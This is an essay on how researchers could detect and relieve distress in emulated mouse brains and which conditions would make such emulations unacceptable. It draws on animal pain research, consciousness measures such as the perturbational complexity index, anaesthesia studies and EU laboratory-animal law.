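A team must notice an emulation's distress to stop the run early, and must find the cause to relieve it. Researchers who work with living mice do both mostly by watching the animal. An emulation may have no visible behavior, but its builders can read and change every neuron in the model. The evidence on how much this access would help comes from living animals and people, and from one simulation far too coarse to count as an emulation.

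### Reading pain from behaviour

In 2010 Dale Langford, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues published a grimace scale for mice. An observer scores a picture of the face, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five features: narrowed eyes, a bulging nose, bulging cheeks, and changes in ear and whisker position. With high-definition video, observers could tell mice in pain from comfortable ones 97% of the time.

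Animals also reveal pain through their choices. In 2001 Francis Colpaert and colleagues offered rats a drink containing the opioid fentanyl, and rats with arthritis drank more of it than healthy ones did. An anti-inflammatory drug made the arthritic rats drink less, which suggests they were drinking for relief rather than pleasure. In 2009 Tamara King, Frank Porreca and colleagues gave rats with injured nerves a spinal painkiller in one chamber and an inactive injection in another. The rats later preferred the first chamber, while uninjured rats had no preference. In the reverse test, researchers hurt an animal in one place and see whether it avoids that place afterwards.

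All these tests need a body. Grimacing requires facial muscles, drinking drugged water requires a mouth and the drug needs a bloodstream to act, and choosing a chamber requires legs. The chamber test also requires memory, so an emulation with fixed synapses would fail it even in an excellent virtual body. A virtual face could also be misleading if a trained controller moved it, the way a trained controller moves the legs of Eon's fly.

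An emulated animal without a body may still be able to learn to seek relief. In 1969 Eberhard Fetz showed that monkeys could learn to raise the firing rate of a single neuron in their motor cortex to earn food. Engineers could connect a few neurons in an emulated mouse's motor cortex to a switch that weakens a suspected pain signal for a few seconds. If the emulation learned to use that switch and ignored a second one that did nothing, that would be better evidence of distress than any pattern of firing. But the emulation would need synapses that can change, and it would have to stay in distress long enough to learn.

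### Neurons that make pain unpleasant

The most promising neural sign of distress so far comes from the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the side of the brain. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (2019), Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues fitted nine mice with miniature head-mounted microscopes and watched about 3,400 neurons there while they pricked the animals' paws or wetted them with very hot or cold water. About 24% of the active neurons responded to at least one of these. A quarter of those, or 6% of the total, responded to pain but not to bad smells, bitter tastes, loud noise or puffs of air. The mice tried harder to get away when more of the pain-responsive cells were active.

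The team then engineered other mice so that a drug would quiet whichever of these cells had fired during a pin prick. With those cells quiet, the mice still noticed a painful stimulus and pulled the paw away, but they tended the paw and tried to escape much less. On a track that was painfully hot at one end and painfully cold at the other, they wandered into the painful zones more often and stayed longer. The experiment shows that these cells contribute to the animal's aversion, which makes their activity a much better sign than one that merely accompanies pain.

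Corder and colleagues say that activity in these cells cannot account for the entire experience of pain. *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions* reports two further groups of cells in the thalamus of mice with facial nerve pain, one for the pain and one for the anxiety that comes with it. The anxiety cells became active later and formed a loop with the brainstem that kept the distress going. In Langford's study, destroying part of the insula reduced the mice's grimaces but not their writhing. Anyone checking an emulation for distress should therefore monitor several brain regions.

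The right cells would be hard to find because in the amygdala they are mixed with cells that respond to sugar, so their position does not identify them. Engineers could instead record the living mouse's amygdala and then match the recorded cells to the scanned ones, as the MICrONS team did in visual cortex. This would be better than pricking the emulation's virtual paw to see which neurons fire, because the prick might cause the pain they want to prevent. The recording should come shortly before the scan, since only 11% of the neurons that Corder and colleagues tracked across days kept a response to pain for more than a week.

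### Measuring whether the brain is in a conscious state

Neurons in the amygdala respond to painful stimuli even in anaesthetised animals, so their firing would not prove that an emulation felt pain. Engineers would also need to know whether it was conscious at the time. The best-tested measure is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which puts a number on how complicated the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* sets out the calculation:

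1. Deliver a pulse to the cortex and record the EEG for the next 300 milliseconds.
2. Estimate where in the cortex the activity arose. For each place and moment, write 1 if there was a significant response and 0 if there was not.
3. Compress this grid of ones and zeros, much as a computer compresses a file. The less it shrinks, the higher the index.

A response that spreads and varies from place to place compresses much less than one that stays in one spot or looks the same everywhere. Typical values are 0.19 to 0.31 in vegetative patients and 0.32 to 0.49 in minimally conscious patients, who show slight but definite signs of awareness.

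*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* tested the index on 24 people with severe brain injuries. The index was above the cutoff for consciousness in 11 of the 12 minimally conscious patients and in four of the 11 patients who showed no sign of awareness. Nobody knows whether those four were conscious or the index was wrong.

The method also works in rodents. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that the index drops sharply in rats under anaesthesia, apparently because neurons briefly fall silent after the pulse, which interrupts communication between regions. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* reports results from a faster variant in 31 mice. The average score was 45.5 awake and 16.5 under the anaesthetic isoflurane, and every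 mouse scored higher awake.

The test would be far easier on an emulation. To test patients, doctors need at least 60 EEG channels and a model of where the signals come from, according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*. With an emulation, engineers could add current to a patch of virtual cortex and read the neurons directly, and each test would take less than a second of subject-time.

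The index does not measure whether an experience is pleasant, and it cannot show that a computer feels anything. Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, calculated it for a simulation of human cortex like the one Goldman and colleagues built. The simulation scored much higher with waking settings than with anaesthetised ones, although it is far too coarse to be a candidate for consciousness in either state. A high score therefore shows only that a model responds as a waking brain does. The score is still useful under Sandberg's principle of assuming the most, because engineers can use it to decide whether to treat the emulation as an awake mouse or an anaesthetised one.

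### Signs from intact brains, applied to broken ones

Researchers trust the amygdala cells because quieting them changed what mice did, and they trust the PCI because it agrees with what people say. Neither check is possible in an emulation without a body, so its builders have to assume that a sign means the same thing in the copy as in the original. This assumption is weakest for a damaged copy, which is also the one most likely to be suffering. If tracing errors had cut the amygdala cells' outputs, the cells could fire constantly without the emulated mouse minding. If the errors had cut the inputs instead, the cells would be silent while the insula and other regions still produced distress.

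Some evidence suggests that the amygdala sign still works after an injury. After Corder and colleagues damaged a nerve in the leg, a light touch excited far more of the pain-responsive cells than before, and the mice began to flee from it. Quieting the cells left the injured mice almost indifferent to a cold floor they would otherwise have avoided. So the sign tracked an abnormal kind of pain. But the correlation between the share of these cells that fired and the vigour of the escape fell from 0.54 before the injury to 0.33 after it. The drop may be chance, because the team measured escape in only five injured mice. These mice also had intact brains, which makes them an easier case than a brain with faulty wiring.

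Engineers could create a digital brain that can suffer without knowing how to bypass its pain centres, because they copy the brain, and a scan can reproduce circuits that nobody understands. Ars Technica argues that if we know enough to create such a brain, we should know enough to bypass those centres, but that would be true if engineers designed the brain instead of copying it.

Bradley and Saad raise the same problem for Emma, their fictional human emulation. Her company could monitor her for brain states that correspond to pain in people and keep her out of them, but for much of her development she is in states outside the normal human range, where the monitoring is unreliable. They add that the company has a reason to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself. Even well-meaning engineers could do this if they adjust parameters until the signs of distress stop,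 because some adjustments will suppress the signs without relieving the distress. Engineers should therefore leave at least one sign of distress out of the tuning and use it only as a check.

Researchers could also reduce the circularity by testing the signs in living animals with comparable damage, such as the *Scn1a* mice or rodents with central pain. If activity in the amygdala cells still predicts what those animals avoid, engineers have more reason to rely on it in an emulation with a similar fault. This would mean more experiments on living animals in pain, so it is worth doing only for common faults.

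An imperfect alarm can still prevent a lot of distress, because the team loses little by stopping a run. In the earlier example, 100 of 2,000 ten-minute runs were distressing throughout. If an alarm stopped 90 of those after one minute and mistakenly stopped a tenth of the comfortable runs, total distress would fall from about 17 hours to just over three, and the team would lose 190 comfortable runs. This assumes the alarm's misses are random. If a single fault both caused the distress and disabled the alarm, the alarm might miss all 100 distressing runs.

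### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg's suggestion of virtual painkillers could mean three things. The simplest is to silence the pain fibres from the virtual body, but this would not relieve central pain. Engineers could instead imitate a drug such as morphine by activating the model's opioid receptors, if it has any. Or they could silence the amygdala cells directly, which is closest to what Corder and colleagues did in living mice.

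Long and Resnik (2025), in *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, consider giving drugs to isolated living brains, including opioids to prevent boredom and loneliness. They acknowledge that dosing would be a serious difficulty, because doctors adjust a dose by watching or asking the patient, and an isolated brain cannot respond. The wrong dose could cause nausea or distress that nobody would notice. The brain might also develop tolerance and then go through withdrawal.

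An emulation avoids some of the difficulties of treating an animal with drugs. Engineers can set and hold the activity of each receptor exactly, and the emulation does not develop tolerance unless somebody has built tolerance into it. Opioids that slow breathing cannot suffocate it, because it has no lungs, but engineers would need to adjust any simulated breathing loop so that the emulation did not feel short of air. They would still have to judge from neural signs whether the dose was enough.

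### Pain without unpleasantness

People who take morphine for severe pain sometimes say that it still hurts but no longer bothers them. Some patients say the same after a cingulotomy, an operation that destroys a small part of the cingulate cortex. Unpleasantness can also occur without a clear sensation of pain. In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man whose stroke had damaged the area of cortex that locates sensations on the body. When a laser heated his hand, he felt something clearly unpleasant somewhere in his arm, but could not say what it was or exactly where. The sensation of pain and its unpleasantness therefore depend on partly separate circuits, and the unpleasantness matters most for welfare.

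In 2009 the philosopher Adam Shriver used this difference to argue that, since people were not going to give up meat from factory farms, we should engineer farm animals that have the sensation of pain without minding it. Part of his evidence was that mice without two enzymes important in the cingulate cortex reacted normally to brief pain but much less than usual to lasting pain. Joshua Johansen, Howard Fields and Barton Manning had also found in 2001 that rats with damage to the front of the cingulate cortex still lifted and licked an injured paw, but did not learn to avoid the place where the injury had happened.

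Removing the capacity for pain suits emulations better than livestock, because engineers could edit a file rather than breed a new kind of animal, and could undo the change afterwards. In *A Model Organism Triptych*, a partly fictional essay, the bioengineers DeAngelo, Ishiyama and Yip describe plans for an "inducible pain free mouse" with a genetic switch that a drug would turn on before any painful procedure. The essay also notes that real mice without a sodium channel that pain fibres need cannot smell, because the nose uses the same channel. In an emulation, engineers could remove the channel from the pain fibres alone.

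Bradley and Saad object that building Emma with a disabled pain centre would probably impair her ability to function, making her worse off and less useful. The amygdala results partly support them. Three quarters of the pain-responsive cells also respond to something else, so removing them all would affect more than pain. When Corder and colleagues quieted these cells, mice that had never tasted sugar water found it more rewarding than usual. The mice also became careless about painful places, but otherwise behaved much as before. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, but engineers can restore an emulated mouse's virtual paw. The objection is strong for a mind that must learn and look after itself for years, but fairly weak for a mouse that runs for ten minutes.

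A more serious problem is that pain is only one kind of suffering, as Ars Technica also notes. Quieting the amygdala cells did not make the mice less anxious. They avoided the exposed arms of a raised maze as much as before. An emulation without unpleasant pain could still be starving, terrified or short of breath. Each of these states needs its own remedy, such as a steady level of leptin for hunger. Removing every unpleasant state at once might leave an emulation that hardly behaves like a mouse, because hunger and fear also drive a healthy mouse to eat, explore and hide.

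### Anaesthesia

If it works, general anaesthesia relieves every kind of distress at once. Propofol makes each inhibitory signal last longer, and Sacha and colleagues imitated this by raising the time that inhibition takes to fade from 5 to 7 milliseconds. They also made the excitatory cells tire a little faster. These changes produced slow waves across the whole simulated cortex, and a test pulse then reached only a few regions. Anaesthetising an emulated cortex might therefore require changing only two parameters.

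The same study also shows, without emphasizing it, how a low PCI could mislead. Ketamine and xenon mainly block one kind of excitatory receptor, and Sacha and colleagues simulated both by making excitation fade faster. This lowered the PCI as much as simulated propofol did. That result fits xenon but not ketamine, which leaves people's response to the pulse complex and often leaves them conscious. Engineers who simulated ketamine this way could see a low score and conclude that the emulation was unconscious, even though a living animal given the drug might be conscious.

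Even ordinary anaesthesia sometimes fails without anyone noticing. In 2017 Robert Sanders and colleagues used a cuff to keep a muscle-paralysing drug out of one forearm of each of 260 patients under general anaesthesia. When a doctor asked them to squeeze a hand, 12 did. Those patients had looked unconscious, and the doctors found out otherwise only because each could still move one hand.

### Blocking activity, and the precedent of BrainEx

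An experiment on pig brains shows how researchers try to keep a brain from waking up while they study it. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) kept 32 brains from pigs slaughtered for food on the BrainEx machine for six hours each. They used drugs to block neurons from firing and kept electrodes on the brain's surface throughout to detect any organised activity. They also had anaesthetics and cooling ready in case such activity appeared, but it never did. The bioethicist Stephen Latham, a co-author, told National Geographic's *Pig brains partially revived hours after death* that restoring consciousness was "even sort of the opposite of a goal".

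The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive* that the flat recording implied "a complete absence of any sort of consciousness". He is very probably right about those six hours, but the recording does not rule out that the brains could have woken. When the team cut slices from the hippocampus and the blockers washed out, the neurons fired normally, which is good reason to think the blockers had been helping to suppress activity.

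Long and Resnik would go further and keep such brains under anaesthetic the whole time. They rely partly on speculative theories that link consciousness to quantum effects inside cells, which are a poor basis for policy. Their better reason is that doctors have often failed to notice that patients were conscious. The question is becoming more pressing because Vrselja has since co-founded Bexorg, a company that tests drugs on disembodied brains for 24 hours at a time, according to Felix's *experiment on live human brains* (2026).

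Emulation projects could adopt most of the BrainEx procedure by choosing the warning sign beforehand, watching for it throughout the run and having the remedy ready. They could also react faster, since a program can halt between time steps. Yale's animal-care committee had decided that the BrainEx work did not need its oversight because the pigs were already dead. The team nevertheless argued that any attempt to sustain brain-wide activity should face a more thorough ethical review. Emulated mammals would raise the same issue, since running one means sustaining such activity.

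Blocking neural firing would limit an emulation project much more than it limited Vrselja and colleagues. A silent pig's brain still has blood vessels that widen, cells that use oxygen and an immune response to study. A typical emulation models almost nothing except the firing of neurons, so silencing it leaves very little to learn. Even with living brains, blocking suits only some experiments. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* compared isolated brains kept going with and without a liver in the circuit. The cortex's electrical activity was one of the results it measured, so drugs that stopped neurons from firing would have ruined the experiment.

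Partial blocking is much more useful because it would let engineers test the breathing circuits with the rest of the brain switched off. A panel like Birch's might require them to test this way. Vrselja and colleagues did something similar when they tested neurons in slices rather than in the whole brain.

### Choosing a remedy that leaves the experiment intact

No single remedy suits every run, since each changes some part of the brain that somebody may want to study.

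| Purpose of the run | Remedies that would leave it intact | Remedies that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the file loads and the wiring is complete | Blocking all activity | None |
| Test the breathing rhythm | Silencing the rest of the brain | Anaesthesia and opioids, which slow breathing |
| Test responses to sights or touch | Muting pain | Deep anaesthesia |
| Watch a seizure spread | Muting pain | Most anaesthetics, which suppress seizures |
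| Study memory loss | Muting pain, if the training is painless | Anaesthesia |
| Test a new painkiller | None completely | Muting pain, anaesthesia and blocking |

Muting pain passes most of these tests, so a team that left pain switched on by default would need a good reason. One reason might be fidelity, since an emulated mouse that does not mind pain is not a faithful copy of the original. Engineers who want to show that their copy is accurate will eventually have to test it with its pain circuits working. They can keep this test short and leave it until they have fixed most of the other faults. Pain circuits are also easier to test gently than fully. For example, a mildly warm virtual floor would show whether the signals reach the right cells.

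Distress is hardest to relieve in research on pain itself. Quieting the amygdala cells would leave the withdrawal reflex intact, so a team could still study how a drug affects the reflex. But patients want a painkiller to stop pain from bothering them, and testing for this requires an emulation that finds pain unpleasant, at least until the drug takes effect. The team can limit the distress by using the weakest stimulus that gives a clear answer and ending each run as soon as it has the measurement.

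## Conditions that would make an emulation unacceptable

Laboratories that are allowed to keep mice must still follow rules about how they treat them, and these rules are a natural place to look for limits on emulations. The rules come from experience with living animals, and how well they suit emulated ones is debatable, since nobody has an emulated mammal to test them on.

### Rules for living laboratory animals

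The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) sorts experiments into four classes by the worst effects an individual animal is likely to feel.

| Class | What the animal is likely to feel | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | Nothing, because it is under general anaesthetic throughout and never wakes | None listed |
| Mild | Brief mild suffering | Short solitary caging of sociable adult mice; breeding altered animals with mild effects |
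| Moderate | Brief moderate or lasting mild suffering | 48 hours without food for adult rats; breeding altered animals with moderate effects |
| Severe | Severe or lasting moderate suffering | Prolonged complete isolation of dogs or primates; breeding animals with disorders such as Huntington's disease; inescapable electric shocks |

Regulators may approve experiments in the severe class. The directive forbids only severe suffering that is likely to be long-lasting and "cannot be ameliorated". A country can allow even this "for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons", but it must tell the European Commission, which can require it to withdraw the permission.

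Researchers must also avoid waiting for animals to die, and instead use humane endpoints, which are signs, fixed in advance, that they should stop the experiment to prevent further suffering. For example, a team testing a vaccine might kill a mouse once it has lost a fifth of its weight. After an experiment, they must kill any animal likely to remain in moderate or severe pain. They may normally reuse an animal only if the earlier procedure was mild or moderate, the animal has fully recovered, the next procedure is not severe, and the reuse follows advice from a vet who has considered everything the animal has been through.

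The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia proposed broader principles in *Principles of Animal Research Ethics* (2020), including a duty to meet animals' basic needs. The philosopher Julian Savulescu quotes their list of these needs in *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*: food and water, shelter, rest, veterinary care, stimulation and exercise, room to move, company for social species, and freedom from disease, injury and serious distress. Under their principles, a laboratory may leave a need unmet only if a justified experiment makes that unavoidable.

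Beauchamp and DeGrazia also set an upper limit on harm that rules out research in which animals would probably "endure severe, long-lasting suffering", except in "rare, extraordinary cases" (quoted in Jake Earl, *Compensation and Limits on Harm in Animal Research*, 2022). DeGrazia admitted to the AMA Journal of Ethics (2024) that the wording is a little vague, and said he would leave the details to people closer to the work.

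None of this law applies to software, including emulations. The directive covers live vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses. A mouse is therefore protected while researchers record its brain, but only until they kill it for the scan.

The directive also requires laboratories to replace live animals with other methods wherever possible, and *No Pain, No Gain?* (Devolder and Eggel, 2019) lists computer simulations as one such method. A regulator could therefore require laboratories to use emulated mice. This would spare living mice, but under Sandberg's principle it would replace one animal with another. Lawmakers could extend the directive to emulations, as they did to cephalopods in 2010 because of evidence that cephalopods feel pain.

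### Whether any suffering should be off limits

An absolute limit rules out some experiments however useful they might be, so it needs a stronger defence than a rule that weighs harm against benefit. Olsson, Nicol and colleagues, in *From Unpleasant to Unbearable*, argue that severe suffering differs in kind from milder suffering. At some point the mechanisms that normally keep pain or fear in check stop working, and the animal can no longer cope. Lack of control makes suffering worse. Animals that can end an unpleasant event do much better than animals that cannot stop the same event. A disembodied emulation controls nothing, so even modest discomfort might become unbearable for it.

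Denmark has had such a limit since 1993, with no exceptions. Its inspectors have turned down experiments on learned helplessness, in which animals typically receive inescapable shocks until they stop trying to escape.

Earl thinks a general upper limit on suffering is a mistake, because researchers can often make up for severe suffering. He imagines two marmosets that have lived equally decent lives for seven years. Researchers give Paulo some slightly painful treatment under anaesthetic and then kill him painlessly. Ana goes through several days of severe pain without anaesthetic, recovers, and spends ten extremely happy years in a sanctuary. The limit would rule out only Ana's experiment, although most people would rather have her life than his. If an animal can't live on after the experiment, Earl suggests "precompensation", giving it extra benefits beforehand.

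A laboratory could compensate an emulation that suffered in an experiment by letting it run for years in comfort, which is a good argument for allowing some experiments. But engineers who are debugging an emulation usually reset it, so the version that suffered gets no compensation, and a badly damaged version might be unable to enjoy anything even if it kept running.

Precompensation fails for a different reason, which is that it counts the same happiness more than once. An emulated mouse would remember the original's life, so if that life was pleasant, each run could count as one bad hour at the end of a good year. A laboratory could then start a thousand runs and use the same year to offset every one. Each run would add suffering without adding any of the happiness that was supposed to make up for it.

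An absolute bar therefore makes most sense where anything is unlikely to make up for the harm and obeying the bar would sacrifice little, or where breaking it would make the harm impossible to estimate. Reviewers can weigh the other conditions against the benefits of the research.

### Five candidate conditions

Suppose the law allows laboratories to emulate mice. A particular emulation could still be unacceptable if:

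1. its brain is awake without adequate input from a body;
2. the run continues after pathological activity has appeared;
3. nobody can detect or relieve its distress;
4. the project has no justified cap on subject-time;
5. the team has no plan for a damaged result.

"Awake" here includes dreaming and similar states, because living brains often have experiences in them.

### An awake brain without adequate bodily input

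Adequate input must at least include a working substitute for every signal whose absence the emulated brain would treat as an emergency. For a mouse, these signals include blood pressure, the stretching of the lungs and leptin. A few equations could probably supply them, so this requirement can be absolute. Teams can still study suffocation in an anaesthetised emulation. Reviewers can instead weigh the loss of sight, sound and smell, because people often enjoy an hour in a dark flotation tank. Ten minutes in the dark would probably be fine for a mouse, but a week would not.

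The directive grades hunger partly by how long an animal goes without food. Two days is moderate for a rat, and less than one day is mild at most. An hour without a simulated stomach could still be worse than mild, because an emulated mouse with no leptin begins that hour as if its fat stores were already gone. Reviewers should therefore judge hunger by the state of the emulated brain instead of the length of the run.

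Neuroscientists who want realistic behaviour could easily accept this condition, because they need most of these signals anyway. Externalists might object that, on their view, giving the emulation a body creates the risk. But a body is the safer choice for anyone unsure which theory is right, because many other theories imply that a disembodied emulation could be suffering, while a well-embodied one is at worst in the position of a mouse in decent conditions.

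The best objection is that the condition is circular, because nobody can know whether a virtual lung works well enough for an emulated brain until that brain has tried to breathe with it.

### Building up to the first waking run

Engineers can learn a great deal about the body before the brain wakes, if they go in stages:

1. **Test the body alone.** They play nerve signals recorded from a living mouse into the simulated heart and lungs, and check that the signals coming back match the living animal's.
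2. **Connect one circuit.** In 1991 Jeffrey Smith and colleagues showed that a thin slice of a newborn rat's brainstem can keep up a breathing rhythm in a dish. A small emulated circuit might likewise drive the virtual lungs while the rest of the brain is off.
3. **Run the whole brain under simulated anaesthesia.** Physiologists have long studied the reflexes that control breathing and blood pressure in anaesthetised animals, so engineers know roughly what to expect. If they end the run before the emulation wakes, it resembles the directive's non-recovery class.
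4. **Wake it briefly.** They run it for one second, then ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes, continuing only if the previous run looked normal. The four runs add up to just over 11 minutes.

The second stage is safest with small circuits, because a whole brainstem might already be conscious on Merker's theory. The third stage's safety depends on the simulated anaesthetic working. Parts that work separately can also fail when combined, and some problems, such as neurons slowly becoming too excitable, take hours or days to develop.

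The first waking run will therefore always carry some risk, as does the first human trial of a new drug, which uses a small dose after a lot of other testing. The objection would invalidate the condition only if "adequate" meant "certain to be comfortable", and no rule for living animals requires that.

### Continuing after pathological activity appears

This condition is a humane endpoint for an animal that may have no facial expressions to show distress. Before the run, the team chooses warning signs, such as neurons firing together across a large area, and programs the computer to stop when one appears. Reaching the endpoint with a living mouse often means killing it and losing the rest of the experiment. A team that stops an emulation keeps the log and the saved state, and can study both without running the emulation. The case for stopping early is therefore stronger than it is with living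 mice.

During debugging, the ban on letting seizures continue can be absolute. An engineer who sees a seizure has already learned that something is wrong, and letting it continue for an hour rarely reveals much more. Epilepsy researchers could not accept this ban because they need the seizures. Reviewers should weigh the benefits of their research and approve in advance how many seizures the emulation may have and how long each may last.

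False alarms are the main difficulty with stopping a run automatically. Healthy brains produce some patterns that look alarming, including sudden bursts of synchronised firing in the hippocampus during rest, so a very sensitive program might stop an emulated mouse that is only falling asleep. Engineers can estimate how often this would happen by running the same program on recordings from healthy living mice. If a healthy mouse sets off the alarm once a day, the program would wrongly stop about one in 144 ten-minute runs, which would be acceptable for any project.

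### Nobody can detect or relieve distress

The directive bans suffering that "cannot be ameliorated". Read literally, this ban would never apply to an emulation, because somebody can always stop the program. But stopping it helps only if somebody notices the suffering, so for an emulation, detecting suffering matters even more than being able to relieve it.

Being unable to recognise distress in an emulation should be an absolute bar on running it awake, because three of the other conditions depend on recognising distress. A team that can't do this doesn't know which endpoints to choose, which runs count as distressing, or whether the emulation is damaged in a way that matters. Reviewers also couldn't weigh the harm against the benefit without knowing how large the harm was.

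Requiring proof that a sign indicates distress in an emulation would amount to Metzinger's moratorium, because nobody has confirmed any such sign. A more workable standard would require at least two independent signs that predict distress in living mice, including mice with similar damage, and a program that stops the run automatically. A team could meet this standard for an ordinary emulated mouse with a body, but not for states that no living animal survives, where a ban seems right.

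Seth and others who doubt that computers can feel would consider the monitoring pointless, but they could probably accept it because engineers have to watch the model's neurons anyway to find their mistakes. Birch's citizen panels might well choose something similar as a proportionate precaution.

### No justified cap on subject-time

Existing rules give emulations almost no protection against repeated runs. If the runs were mild or moderate, an emulated mouse that engineers reset to an earlier state after each one would pass the directive's test for reuse every time, because the reset would fully restore its health and leave no new experiences for a vet to consider. The directive also assesses severity for each animal, so ten thousand mild runs would still count as mild.

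A project should state in advance how much subject-time it needs and why less would not answer its research question. A cap on subject-time can be an absolute requirement, though its size depends on the benefit. Researchers already have to justify how many living mice they use, so the task would be familiar. Funders would probably welcome it because computing time is expensive.

Savulescu's test for animal research can help us think about the size of the cap. He asks which rules we would choose if we might be reborn as either a person who benefits or one of the animals. If a project runs 10,000 versions of a mouse to help a hundred patients, someone equally likely to be any of them has a 99% chance of being a version of the mouse. That person would want the runs to be comfortable and a very good reason for each distressing one.

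A cap on all subject-time would count a happy month against a project more heavily than a terrible hour, which would discourage laboratories from giving emulations long, comfortable lives. A better cap would cover only time that is distressing or unchecked. Teams would then have a reason to check more of their runs, but also to call doubtful ones comfortable, so someone outside the team should review a sample.

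### No plan for a damaged result

A written plan for handling a damaged emulation can be an absolute requirement that almost anyone could accept, because it takes little effort to write. The plan would name the person who decides whether to repair, store or delete the emulation, the signs that person should go by, and everyone who may hold a copy.

Some would say the requirement to have a plan is too easy to satisfy, because a team could just write "delete everything." Deletion would usually be the right decision for an emulated mouse in severe distress. The plan matters more for an emulated monkey. It also matters more for any file that leaves the laboratory, because the laboratory can't delete copies it has given away.

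Others would want a much stricter condition. DeGrazia and Sebo, in *Necessary Conditions for Morally Responsible Animal Research*, argue that researchers may use animals only if the animals have lives worth living. Savulescu similarly thinks we should create a sentient animal for research only if we can give it a minimally decent life. A faulty version that wakes, has a seizure and disappears a minute later doesn't have such a life, unless we count the original mouse's life as part of its own. Requiring every version to meet this standard separately would forbid a lot of debugging. Few engineers could accept that, but the standard is a good reason to find as many faults as possible before the brain wakes.

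### Four test cases

The conditions give fairly clear answers in four difficult cases, although one of the answers is wrong until the first condition changes.

| Case | Closest class for a living animal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A silent isolated mouse cortex | Non-recovery | Acceptable while it stays silent |
| An embodied mouse with frequent seizures | Severe | Unacceptable in debugging, sometimes acceptable in epilepsy research |
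| A well-embodied monkey with no companions | Severe if prolonged | Acceptable only for short runs |
| A mouse without unpleasant pain, rerun 10,000 times | Mild for each run | Acceptable if the team also controls fear, hunger and thirst |

The silent cortex has no input, and its neurons hardly fire. It is probably no more conscious than a deeply anaesthetised mouse, so engineers can run it for as long as they like. But if they then tune it to recordings from waking mice, they need a new assessment. The directive similarly requires researchers to get fresh approval for project changes that may harm the animals.

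If the embodied mouse has seizures because of a bug, the engineers should stop and look for the cause. If the team wants to test an epilepsy drug, the seizures have a purpose, and the emulation might replace living mice with epilepsy. A living mouse this ill would probably be in the severe class, so reviewers should still ask for a strong justification. They could allow runs just long enough for one seizure, starting from a calm saved state, with pain and fear muted if this doesn't interfere with the test. Leaving the mouse to have seizures all weekend would be unacceptable in either case.

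An emulated monkey meets all five conditions as they stand if its organs work, it has no seizures, and its keepers monitor it, limit how long it runs and have a plan. It could still be miserable if it is alone. The European Union classes prolonged isolation of primates as severe, alongside inescapable shocks, but a short time alone as only mild for a mouse. The first condition should therefore cover company as well as bodily signals, as Beauchamp and DeGrazia's list of needs does. The monkey could then be kept alone for an hour, as living monkeys are in many experiments, but a project lasting weeks would have to provide companions.

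If each of the painless mouse's 10,000 runs lasts ten minutes, it lives through 69 days. If all of that time is comfortable, the number of runs is not a reason to object. But muting pain doesn't remove fear, hunger or thirst. If the mouse is afraid for the first minute of every run, the project causes nearly a week of fear, even though no single run looks more than mildly bad. So the team should check the first few runs for these states as carefully as for pain.

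### Whether the rules would reward damage

Most of these conditions apply only to a brain that may be able to suffer, so a laboratory could try to avoid them by damaging the emulation. This can be harmless, for example if engineers remove the arousal systems before the first run and the brain never becomes conscious. Savulescu compares creating an animal that will never be conscious with preventing a conscious one from coming into existence, and he thinks neither wrongs an animal.

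He objects much more to reducing a conscious animal's capacity for pain, because the animal may then injure itself, or people may keep it in more crowded conditions. Devolder and Eggel defend engineering most research animals so that pain bothers them less. They respond to the complaint that this would only treat a symptom and might delay the end of animal experiments by pointing out that we give methadone to people with drug addictions while still trying to prevent addiction.

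Savulescu's objection is weak for emulations, because engineers can repair a virtual body and undo the edit. Careless handling is a more serious worry, and Devolder and Eggel admit they can't rule it out. A team that believes its mouse can't suffer may stop checking for hunger and fear, which the mouse can still feel.

The worst kind of damage would hide distress without relieving it. Engineers could exclude the outputs of the amygdala's pain cells from the monitoring program, or delete the neurons that move the virtual face, and the emulation would look calmer. The directive forbids giving living animals drugs that stop them showing pain unless they also have adequate anaesthesia or pain relief, and emulations need the same rule. An edit should exempt a laboratory from a condition only if evidence from living animals shows that a similar change removes the distress itself, or consciousness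 altogether.

A laboratory should not be able to argue that a damaged emulation needs less care because of how it was made. Savulescu points out that breeding mules for hard work doesn't entitle people to work them as hard as they like. If builders leave out dopamine and the emulated mouse hardly moves, reviewers should still ask whether it is hungry or in pain.

### Who would enforce the conditions

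A legal limit on suffering can exist for years without stopping many experiments. *Reviewing the Review*, a study of how Sweden reviews animal experiments, reports that the country had never handled a project it judged to exceed the EU's limit. By July 2019, according to Olsson and colleagues, no member state had told the Commission that it was using the exception to this limit. Perhaps nobody proposes such experiments, but several hundred review bodies also decide for themselves what "severe" and "long-lasting" mean, and the Commission's guidance describes a study of severe, prolonged arthritis in mice as something they could authorise. Canada's guidance calls sustained or inescapable severe pain highly questionable or unacceptable whatever the expected results, yet 2% of the country's research animals were in such experiments in 2017.

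Chomanski doubts that committees or animal welfare laws would protect emulations reliably. He notes that critics question whether research review boards protect their subjects, and there is no agreed way to measure how well the boards work. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and some legal scholars think the authorities enforce it poorly. A new licensing body for emulations might do no better, because the people running it could put their own interests or those of a well-organised lobby first.

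For human emulations, Chomanski prefers competing protection agencies, which the emulations would pay from their earnings and could leave if the service was bad. An emulated mouse can't earn money, sign a contract or complain, so he suggests letting other people sue on its behalf and keep some of the damages. He recognises that these people would then profit from abuse, and hopes that the builders' liability insurers would help to prevent it. He also worries that countries might weaken their definitions of abuse to attract research, and says he doesn't know how to solve this.

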